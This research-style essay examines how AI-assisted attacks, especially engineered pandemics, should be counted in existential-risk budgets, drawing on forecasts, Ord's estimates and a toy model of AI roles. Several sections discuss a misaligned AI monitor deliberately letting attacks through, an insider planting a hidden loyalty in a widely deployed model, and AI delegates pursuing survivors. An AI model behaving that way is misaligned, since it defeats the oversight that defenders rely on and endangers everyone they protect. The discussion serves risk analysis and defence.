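The laboratory trial is more informative about physical work than any of the software tests, although Hong and colleagues designed it to study something else. It measured how well an AI adviser can teach people unfamiliar manual tasks, which the thirty people in the compound would have to learn when a motor or a power supply broke. The AI's help was modest at best, and the participants still preferred to watch a video. The people in the compound would have years to learn instead of eight weeks, and probably a much better AI, but they would not have unlimited attempts in a fully equipped laboratory, as the participants did.

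## Attackers facing defenders who also have AI

Police, soldiers or other people's AI could end a pursuit long before the attacker's machines wore out. The inheritance argument assumes that nobody stops the attacker. Writers on AI takeover often assume the same about a misaligned AI, but with better reason, since the AI may already be working for the people who would have to stop it.

### When defenders' tools fail together

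A power company, a police force and an army might all use copies of the same few AI models to watch for trouble. If one of those models is misaligned, its copies are already inside the institutions that would resist it, and the defenders' tools may all fail at once. A human attacker doesn't normally have this advantage, because controlling his own copy of a model doesn't give him control of the defenders' copies.

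Suppose that ten organisations each use an AI monitor with a 10% chance of missing a given attack. If the monitors miss attacks for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if they are copies of one model, and there is a 10% chance that this model would deliberately let the attack through, the chance that all ten fail is at least 10%, so ten monitors are hardly better than one.

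Human attackers can benefit from a weaker version of this effect, because copies of a model share its mistakes. An attack that one copy misses may get past the others too. But these mistakes are unintentional, and once somebody notices the problem, the developer can fix it in every copy. A misaligned monitor would have a reason to hide its failure and resist the fix.

Many agents can also go wrong together while others don't. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took no part. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that stays out of an attack may not warn anyone. Defenders could also use models from several developers, which would help unless similar training had given all the models the same fault.

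Computing power also matters because it determines how many copies of an AI each side can run. The thirty people in the sealed compound had 4,000 chips, so a government with 400,000 similar chips could run a hundred copies of the same model for every one of theirs. But a misaligned AI in widespread use would run largely on computers that its opponents were paying for.

### How far attackers' models trail

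An attacker who wants an AI that no company can monitor or shut off would probably need an "open-weight" model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, bases this figure on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag grew to six months when the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. The gap averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

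On hacking, the gap seems to have narrowed instead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. CAISI (2026), AISI's counterpart in the US government, also assessed GLM-5.2, and the release dates of the models with matching results imply similar lags.

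| Tester | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | The best at each date | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
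| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

The general figures for how far open-weight models trail the leading ones may well be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month estimate nearly eight months.

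The lag also depends on the task. Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 beat two leading US models at finding known security flaws but trailed both at working out how to exploit them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking.

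If time horizons double every four months, an attacker four months behind has an AI with half the time horizon of the defenders' best, and an attacker eight months behind has one with a quarter. This lag helps the defenders, but not decisively, because much of the work of pursuing survivors can be split into short jobs that an older model could do. AISI treats the lag mainly as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It also warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other abilities.

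### Who can use the strongest models

Throughout 2026, developers have limited access to their strongest models, sometimes at the government's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. Anthropic got permission to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, two weeks after the government had effectively banned it. In September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

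The clearest example is GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which OpenAI released in November to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. An attacker with the same model might have found many of these flaws first. The head start protects people only if they install the fixes before someone else finds the same flaws.

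These limits tend to be temporary. OpenAI expected to make GPT-5.6 Sol more widely available within weeks. The limits can also hold defenders back. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that OpenAI's restrictions on its programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. Restricting a closed model does not hinder an attacker who was going to use an open-weight one anyway.

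Companies can also notice some misuse of the models they host. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. We can't tell from these cases how many others Anthropic missed. If those users had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen their requests.

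### Whether AI helps biological attackers first

Some people argue that humanity should build an aligned superintelligence quickly because it could protect everyone from engineered plagues. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), disputes this:

1. Nobody can make a disease that would kill everyone today, because science doesn't yet know how.
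2. AI speeds up science in general. If it packs a century of progress into a decade, knowledge that humanity would otherwise have had in 2126 arrives by 2036.
3. AI that refuses to help with weapons doesn't prevent this, because the dangerous knowledge comes from ordinary progress in biology.
4. The danger therefore grows until AI has complete control over what people can do with biology.
5. That period is short only if AI goes very quickly from helping scientists to controlling everything, which would leave little time to align it.

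The writer sets aside whether attack or defence is easier, arguing that sufficiently advanced science would raise the ability to cause extinction from about zero to something above zero either way. This seems to be the weakest step, because whether a disease could kill everyone depends partly on defences such as vaccines, air filtering and isolation. If these improve as fast as the science behind an attack, the chance of extinction might stay close to zero.

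One reader similarly replies that the argument assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the means of managing it. The reader gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which is extremely good at finding security flaws. A phased release helps defenders first, the reader says, because even a small lead gives them time to patch every flaw the model can find. Another reader thinks defence has the advantage in computer security but doubts that the same is true of biology, saying that nobody knows and the evidence isn't encouraging.

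Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI's help to attackers can improve as fast as computing does, but the physical infrastructure that protects people from disease cannot. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of RAND research, also concludes that biology currently favours the attacker. Governments are investing in defence, however. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, described in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, has £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Defence could well keep up in computer security, but in biology this depends on how quickly people build physical infrastructure, which AI can't simply copy.

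Another reply is that policing works, since "men with guns, skillfully deployed" are a fairly successful countermeasure. The post accepts that governments should stop terrorists, but argues that AI makes this harder unless there is totalitarian control over society. That overstates the difficulty, because police can catch most plotters without controlling everyone. But catching most of them may not be enough. If police stop 99% of plots, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% with ten plots and 63% with a hundred. It therefore helps a great deal that so few people want everyone dead.

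A reader also suggested steering AI towards defence and monitoring, such as watching for the early steps of a biological attack. They thought this could gain a lot of time, though probably not an unlimited amount.

### After the institutions collapse

Nearly all of these defences depend on a functioning society. Police, disease surveillance and companies that monitor their users might stop an attack before the first strike, but they could do little once most of their staff were dead. The best closed models would stop running when their data centres shut down. An attacker running an open-weight model on his own chips might then have the best AI still working, even if it had been eight months behind the closed models before the attack.

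Survivors could have open-weight models too. Someone with a computer and solar panels could ask one for advice about growing food, treating illness or staying out of sight. But they would need to have downloaded it beforehand, and few would have drones or other machines for it to control.

Some survivors might also be soldiers. If the first strike killed 99.99% of people everywhere, an army of a million would have about a hundred left, probably scattered. But submarine crews and people in sealed bunkers would be more likely to escape a disease, and they would have weapons and training. The sealed compound would be much more vulnerable if even one such crew found it.

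An attacker who is pursuing survivors has already beaten the defences meant to stop him, so he is likely to be more capable than the average plotter. Good defences may therefore make catastrophes much rarer without giving much protection to the people who survive one.

A human attacker who destroys society gets rid of his opponents but also loses the industry his machines depend on. A misaligned AI that already controlled the defenders' tools might be able to defeat them without losing that industry.

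### A lone person, a group, an insider and a state

How much AI a human attacker could use, and how much resistance he would meet, depends on who he is.

| Attacker | AI he could command | Resistance before the first strike | Position after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone person | An open-weight model on a few chips, or a hosted model whose provider can watch him | Police, suppliers, AI companies and anyone who notices him | Must repair everything himself |
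| Small group | Much the same, with more chips | The same, plus members who may betray the plan | Can share the work until people die or give up |
| Insider at an AI company | Perhaps the best unreleased model, on the company's computers | Colleagues, security staff and the company's own monitoring | Loses the model when the data centres stop, unless he has a copy and the means to run it |
| State | Its own models, data centres, factories and armed forces | Rival states with comparable AI, and its own officials and soldiers | Best placed to keep machines running, and least likely to want everyone dead |

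RAND (2026) similarly argues that different attackers call for different defences. Cutting off access to materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, but a well-funded group or a state can often find a way around. Against them, the aim is to make an attack harder or detection more likely. RAND also recommends pooling warning signs. If someone approaches several AI models and several suppliers, each contact may look harmless on its own. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the report, notes that the pattern can be clear when the signals are viewed together.

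States are the most powerful attackers but have the least motive. *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper on pandemic defence, argues that pandemic weapons would be strategically useless to states, because they spread slowly and kill indiscriminately, but that terrorists might release them. A reader of the LessWrong post makes the same point about states and thinks some have probably been able to engineer a world-ending disease for decades. If so, the post's first step is wrong, and such an attack hasn't happened more because attackers lacked the motive than because they lacked the knowledge. Another reader suggests that a state about to collapse might be an exception.

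Misuse comes closest to misalignment when the attacker is an insider at an AI company. He may be able to use the best model available without a lag. More seriously, an insider who could influence a model's training might give it a hidden loyalty to himself. If the company then sold that model widely, copies of it would be inside the institutions that should resist him. All ten monitors in the earlier example could fail together, just as they would if the model were misaligned. A government that controlled a leading developer could do the same, though rival states would probably rely on other models.

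The insider would still have to get past his colleagues and the company's tests, and defenders who discovered the loyalty in one copy would know to suspect every other copy. He would also have to be one of the very few people who want nobody to survive. But if he gave a widely used model that aim, survivors would face the same opponent as in a misaligned takeover, with the same control over the tools they had relied on.

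## How a risk budget should count AI-assisted attacks

Suppose an insider at an AI company gave a widely used model the aim of killing everyone, and the model did so with an engineered disease. A researcher could attribute the extinction to AI, pandemics or terrorism. The choice affects any risk budget, a published list of estimates that divides total existential risk among its causes. People use these lists to compare causes and decide where money should go, so they need to know which entry or entries an AI-assisted attack belongs to.

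### What Ord's estimates include

The best-known risk budget, in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, gives 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord meant the figures to show the right order of magnitude and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. By that standard, the risk from AI could be about 3% to 30% and the risk from pandemics about 1% to 10%, so either could be larger.

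In February 2024 Ord reviewed the estimates. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the originals heavily and thought none had changed much. He judged that nuclear risk had risen, because of the war in Ukraine, a likely arms race and a collapse in funding for arms-control work, and that climate risk had fallen, because the most extreme emissions and warming looked less likely. He called the changes in pandemic and AI risk mixed. For example, Covid vaccines had arrived much sooner than experts expected, but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models had learned a great deal about human values from what people write, but competition between the largest companies had intensified.

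Ord discussed terrorists who get help from language models in the part of the talk about pandemics, so he seems to count an AI-assisted plague as a pandemic. What his AI estimate includes is less clear. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, listed five things that "unaligned AI" might cover:

1. AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want.
2. AI that tries to do what they want but makes catastrophic mistakes.
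3. AI that does what its operators want but not what the rest of humanity wants, for example because the operators are malicious.
4. AI that follows the values people think they have, when these differ from the values they really have or should have.
5. AI that isn't an agent but makes the world more dangerous as a side effect, for example by destabilising nuclear strategies.

The third item is misuse. Ord's chapter concentrates on the first item, but it also mentions the threat of "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems". Aird saw three ways to read Ord's 1 in 10 estimate. It might cover all five items, it might cover some and treat the rest as negligible, or it might cover some and give no estimate for the rest even though they are serious. The second reading is hard to believe, because Ord's table lists a risk as small as one in a billion, and misuse of powerful AI is surely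 more likely than that. On the third reading, the total risk from AI is higher than 1 in 10, which would worry Aird more because he suspected that each of the first four items contributes substantially.

Ord already counts plagues under pandemics, so for them the ambiguity affects only whether he counts them twice. Other kinds of misuse may not be counted at all. For example, a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI could belong under unaligned AI or under Ord's "other anthropogenic risks", which include dystopias and which he put at 1 in 50.

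### Doubts about the pandemic figure

If AI-assisted plagues belong under pandemics, it matters whether Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about right. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) found no argument for this number in Ord's discussion of pandemics. Ord points out that dangerous pathogens have escaped from laboratories, that a growing number of people can use biotechnology, that the Soviet Union had 9,000 scientists working on biological weapons, and that a few groups have wanted to kill on a huge scale. Thorstad accepts most of this, but doesn't see how it leads to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. A thousand-page report commissioned by the US government in 2014 on the risks of making pathogens more dangerous in the laboratory modelled at most 80 million deaths, about 1% of the people then alive. A weapons expert quoted by Thorstad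 thinks the Soviet programme never produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

Thorstad also denies that Aum Shinrikyo set out to destroy humanity, although ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an aim close to that. If Thorstad is right, the standard example of a group that wanted to kill nearly everyone is a bad one, and attacks meant to leave no survivors may be even rarer than they seem.

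Thorstad shows that Ord's number lacks support, not that it is too high. One reader replied that Ord's estimate covers the whole century, that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085 yet. This is fair, but it justifies uncertainty more than it justifies 1 in 30. Ord also points to the growing number of people who can use biotechnology, but many of them will be developing tests, treatments and vaccines.

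Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave lower figures than Ord. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.01% from engineered pathogens, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.38% from AI. They thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought the existential risk from engineered pandemics was about 33 times as large as the risk from nuclear war. Ord's figures should be higher because he also counts permanent losses that leave many people alive, but that probably doesn't explain why he ranks the two threats in the opposite order.

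Estimates of such small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. According to another reader, members of the public who answered the institute's extinction questions in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it probably influenced the tournament's participants less.

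### How forecasters assign a plague made with AI

A forecaster who expects terrorists to use AI has to decide which domain's question should count their attacks. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers asked how likely each domain was to be "responsible for" human extinction. If terrorists could not have made a disease without AI, AI is responsible in the sense that the deaths would not have happened otherwise, while the pathogen is responsible in the sense that it killed people. A forecaster could easily use the first sense for AI and the second for pathogens, and so count the same attack twice.

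The organisers did rule out one overlap by excluding natural pathogens from the tournament's question about extinction from non-anthropogenic causes (causes that people did not create, such as asteroids). *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* quotes this rule. A similar rule for AI would have to say whether a plague that people made with AI's help counts as an AI catastrophe, a biological one or both.

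The *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, has separate questions on the likely causes of a global catastrophe. In one, 468 forecasters gave a 25% chance that a catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". In a parallel question from Tamay, 219 forecasters gave a 27% chance that it will be "due to biotechnology or bioengineered organisms".

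A plague that terrorists made with AI easily fits the second wording. Whether it fits the first depends on what counts as failure, because an AI that helps a terrorist has done what its user wanted but not what its developer wanted. A plague that a misaligned AI released would fit both wordings, so forecasters answering either question could reasonably count it.

The clearest rule comes from Ajeya Cotra, who put existential risk at roughly 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology in an online forum post, *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025). She had largely taken the biological figure from a colleague. When a reader asked whether it included catastrophes in which AI played a part, she guessed that it included people who use AI to invent worse bioweapons and then release them, deliberately or by accident, but excluded misaligned AIs that use bioweapons to take over.

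Cotra's rule assigns each plague to one category, depending on whether a human or an AI was behind it. This makes it better for adding up the figures than the tournament's or Metaculus' wordings. But it treats all human-led plagues alike. An attack in which the AI only answered questions would count under biology, and so would one in which the attacker released a disease and left an AI delegate to hunt down the survivors, although the second is much more likely to end in extinction.

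### Double counting and omission

Suppose, using invented figures, that the true risk of extinction is 10% from misaligned AI, 1% from plagues that people make with AI's help, and 2.3% from all other plagues. Counting each risk once gives a total of 13.3%, though adding them is an approximation because humanity can go extinct only once. If the people who estimate AI risk and the people who estimate pandemic risk both include AI-assisted plagues, the total rises to 14.3%. If each group leaves them out because it assumes the other has covered them, the total falls to 12.3%.

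Neither mistake changes the total much, but leaving AI-assisted plagues out of the pandemic entry cuts that entry by nearly a third, from 3.3% to 2.3%. Adding them to the AI entry raises it only from 10% to 11%. Where these attacks are counted therefore matters much more to people who work on pandemics than to people who work on AI.

Omitting AI-assisted attacks is probably the easier mistake to overlook. An expert on disease might project the risk from the history of biological weapons, without allowing for what AI will add. An expert on AI might consider only systems that escape human control. Each estimate would reasonably answer the question its author had in mind, and a reader who listed them together would not see that anything was missing.

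### Whether biology could be half of AI risk

In an online forum question titled *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk right*, the writer observed that people who warn about AI increasingly use AI-made bioweapons as their example, and asked how much of AI risk these weapons account for. An estimate could help AI safety grantmakers decide whether to fund biosecurity too, and help people choose which problem to work on.

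The writer added up Metaculus' forecasts for all the possible causes of a global catastrophe, got 132%, and suggested that the extra 32 points might come from catastrophes that counted under two causes. If half of the 27% for biotechnology also counted as AI, that overlap would be roughly 15 points, almost half of AI's share at the time. The writer found this suspiciously high and warned against drawing conclusions from it.

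The warning was justified, because overlap is only one possible explanation for the 32 points. Different people forecast each question, so the answers need not add up to 100%. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* adds that several catastrophes could happen by 2100, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered plague in 2060. The separate forecasts could then correctly add up to more than 100% even if each catastrophe had a single cause.

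Other estimates set an upper limit on the share of AI risk that comes from people using AI to make plagues. If every engineered pandemic involved AI and Ord's AI estimate included all of them, they would make up a third of it. The same calculation with the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, 25% for AI and 2% for biology, gives a limit of 8%. Either share could reach a half only if it also counted plagues released by misaligned AIs.

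The commenters on the forum question did include AI-assisted attacks. One, titotal, thinks that biology accounts for nearly all of AI's ability to cause extinction in the near term, and asks which other method could work better than deploying bioweapons "(and attacking the survivors)". Another disagrees, arguing that AI close to human level might help sophisticated attackers considerably, but that there are few of them, biology is hard, and the same AI speeds up defence. This commenter thinks AI at or above human level would be far more dangerous, but could harm people in so many ways that closing off one would make little difference.

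The two commenters disagree about how a misaligned AI would kill people. We can learn little from this about how often human attackers will use AI to make plagues, or how close those plagues would come to killing everyone. But Titotal makes an important concession by mentioning survivors, which is that the disease would need a follow-up to kill them.

The dispute also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), forecasters gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, and an 8% chance that a biological one would. Combined with the shares above, these figures suggest that 11 in every 100 global catastrophes would be AI disasters on that scale and about two would be biological ones, even though the two causes produce catastrophes about equally often. Biology could therefore be behind a large share of AI catastrophes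 but a much smaller share of the worst ones.

These forecasts are shaky. The 45% has a range of 13% to 86%. *Is it so much to ask* points out that Metaculus users gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100, while their answers to the Ragnarök questions implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Both could be true, because a 95% loss would still leave about 400 million people alive. For the same reason, the 45% and the 8% don't measure the chance that humanity never recovers.

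### A model with invented numbers

A budget would be clearer if it gave two numbers for each cause:

existential risk = chance of a global catastrophe × no-recovery factor

The no-recovery factor is the probability that a global catastrophe, if one happens, ends in extinction or some other permanent loss. If the factor for engineered pandemics were 8%, the Metaculus figure for a population loss of 95% or more, the chance of a global biological catastrophe within a century would have to be about 42% to match Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate but thinks 42% is too high must believe the factor for engineered pandemics is above 8%.

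The numbers in this model are invented to show how its parts interact. Suppose misaligned AI has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the no-recovery factor for that catastrophe is 0.5. The existential risk is then 5%.

Suppose also that the chance of a global catastrophe from an AI-assisted attack is 2%. In 80% of those catastrophes the AI is only an adviser, in 18% it is a directed operator, and in 2% it is a delegate. The no-recovery factors are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, because pursuit without the attacker is possible only with a delegate and a delegate might be as persistent as a misaligned AI. The three contributions are:

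- Adviser: 2% × 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.016%
- Directed operator: 2% × 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.018%
- Delegate: 2% × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.020%

Together they come to 0.054%, about 1% of the total existential risk from AI. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Case | Chance of a catastrophe from an AI-assisted attack | Adviser / operator / delegate | Existential risk from attacks | Share of the AI total |
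|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 80 / 18 / 2 | 0.054% | 1% |
| Full inheritance, with a factor of 0.5 in every role | 2% | Any | 1% | 17% |
| More delegates | 2% | 62 / 18 / 20 | 0.23% | 4% |
| More attacks | 10% | 80 / 18 / 2 | 0.27% | 5% |
| More of both | 10% | 62 / 18 / 20 | 1.15% | 19% |

If recovery from every AI-assisted attack is as unlikely as after a takeover, as in the second row, the risk is more than 18 times as high as in the starting case. Treating every such attack as an ordinary pandemic, with a factor of 0.01, gives a risk of 0.02%, a little over a third of the starting figure.

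Delegates account for one in 50 of the catastrophes in the starting case but 37% of the existential risk. If one more attack in every hundred used a delegate instead of an adviser, existential risk would rise by about 0.01 percentage points. For attackers who use AI only as an adviser to add as much risk, the chance of a catastrophe would have to rise from 2% to 3%.

The last row may be more realistic for the future than the two before it. If AI becomes good enough to act as a delegate, it will probably also be a better adviser and operator, so attacks of all kinds could become more frequent at the same time. But misaligned AI would probably also become more dangerous, which would reduce the attackers' share.

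That share depends just as much on the estimate of misalignment risk. If misalignment risk were only 0.12%, the median sceptic's figure in the 2023 debate, and the attackers' 0.054% stayed the same, attacks would make up 31% of the AI total. But someone that sceptical would probably lower the 0.054% too. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks.

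### What spending can achieve

A large risk isn't necessarily the best one to spend money on. Aird makes this point about Ord's estimates, which mainly concern the size of the risks rather than how easy they are to reduce or how many people already work on them. The benefit of spending depends on the size of the risk and the fraction the money would remove. In the model's starting case, a project that removed one part in a thousand of the misalignment risk would lower existential risk by 0.005 percentage points. A project that removed a tenth of the risk from AI-assisted attacks would lower it by 0.0054 points. The two projects would be about equally valuable, although the misalignment risk is more than 90 times as large.

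At the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, for example, AI is 12.5 times as large a risk as biology, yet she suggested that a number of capable generalists should move from AI safety to biosecurity. She argued that biosecurity was much more neglected and had more straightforward work available, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and improving ways to sterilise air and surfaces. The move would be worthwhile only if a person could remove at least 12.5 times as large a fraction of biological risk as they would have removed of AI risk. She also noted that comparing the two figures probably favours AI safety work somewhat, because protection against disease would also help if a misaligned AI used a bioweapon.

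*AIxBio looks pretty bad* makes a similar case. People at the front of the field told its writer that biosecurity has a clear plan and available funding, but too few people who can run a large project themselves. The writer would send the next three to five such people into biosecurity. In an interview with Wiblin, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argues that the field has worried too much about whether AI helps novices and invested too little in defensive technologies.

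Not everyone thinks biosecurity is neglected. A summary of *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* describes work against pandemics as established and well funded, with treaties, reporting standards and safety protocols that AI lacks. Both views could be right, since health agencies spend a lot on ordinary disease and Cotra means work on much worse outbreaks.

Thorstad's reply to Cotra, that there is little evidence for existential risk from biology, is a more serious objection, because a very small risk can't justify much spending even if it is easy to reduce. Cotra's colleague answered with the example of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that life uses. If the biological risk were 0.02% instead of 2%, work on it would have to remove 1,250 times as large a fraction of the risk as work on AI does to achieve the same total reduction.

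However, a budget of existential risk leaves out most of the harm that AI-assisted attacks would do. In the starting case, humanity would eventually recover from about 97% of the global catastrophes that attackers caused. Preventing these catastrophes would still save an enormous number of lives, and someone who cares about saving lives for its own sake has a strong reason to fund biosecurity even if Thorstad is right.

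### Sorting the budget by role

Some measures would protect against a disease whether a human attacker or a misaligned AI released it, and Ord is enthusiastic about two of them. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, from a patient or from waste water, and could reveal a new disease before anyone has symptoms. Better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could clean the air in shared buildings. Both measures would work against a wide range of pathogens, require little from the public and help defenders much more than attackers.

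*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* also suggests why AI has no equivalent of clean air. Pathogens attack human bodies, whereas AI could also attack computer systems, infrastructure and social and economic institutions. Protection against disease therefore works well against one method of attack but leaves people exposed to others.

Other measures help against only some attackers. The next table sorts attackers by the role AI plays and includes misaligned AI for comparison. Its entries are judgements based on how each kind of attack works.

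| Measure | Adviser | Directed operator | Delegate | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pathogens, cleaning air, stockpiling protective equipment | Helps against disease | Helps against disease | Helps against disease | Helps against disease |
| Keeping the strongest models away from attackers | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps little |
| Making AI do what its user wants | May help the attacker | May help the attacker | May help the attacker | Helps |
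| Making AI refuse to take part in mass killing | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps if the refusal is reliable |
| Making agents stop unless a person regularly renews their orders | No effect | Helps little | Helps | Helps |
| Protecting robots, factories and data centres from takeover | No effect | Helps somewhat | Helps | Helps |
| Refuges and food stocks | Helps | Helps somewhat | Helps little | Helps little |

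Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers may be able to remove its refusals and its limits on independent action, so these safeguards work best on models that companies host. Even then, the delegate column is more like the misaligned AI column than the adviser column. An attack with an AI adviser is much like ordinary terrorism, and people can prepare for it in similar ways, by preventing the first strike and helping survivors last until they can rebuild. Defending against a delegate or a misaligned AI requires someone who can stop the machines.

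A budget that separates only misuse from misalignment hides this similarity. In the model's last case, with more attacks and more delegates, delegates contribute 1 percentage point of existential risk and misaligned AI contributes 5. Suppose a better way of shutting down runaway agents removed a tenth of both. It would lower existential risk by 0.6 percentage points, but a funder who counted only the misalignment risk would credit it with 0.5 and undervalue it by a sixth.

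A biosecurity project that prevented a tenth of the attacks that use AI as an adviser or operator would lower existential risk by only 0.015 percentage points. But it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points, because those attacks are common in this case and rarely become existential catastrophes. If the budget puts all human-led attacks in one entry, a funder can't see how differently these two projects affect risk.

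The distinction between misuse and misalignment is still useful for preventing attacks, because police can restrain people but not a model with dangerous aims of its own. It is probably best to keep the distinction and divide misuse by role, showing the chance of a catastrophe and the no-recovery factor separately for each. Estimators would need a shared rule for classifying attacks that involve both misuse and misalignment, such as one that an AI widens against its owner's wishes, though which rule they choose matters less than using it consistently.

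Estimators who tried this would have at least some evidence about what people and AI each did. Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign described which decisions people had made and how much of the work Claude had done. If companies published the same details for every serious incident, estimators could see whether attackers were handing over more of the decisions to AI. The model's results are very sensitive to that trend.
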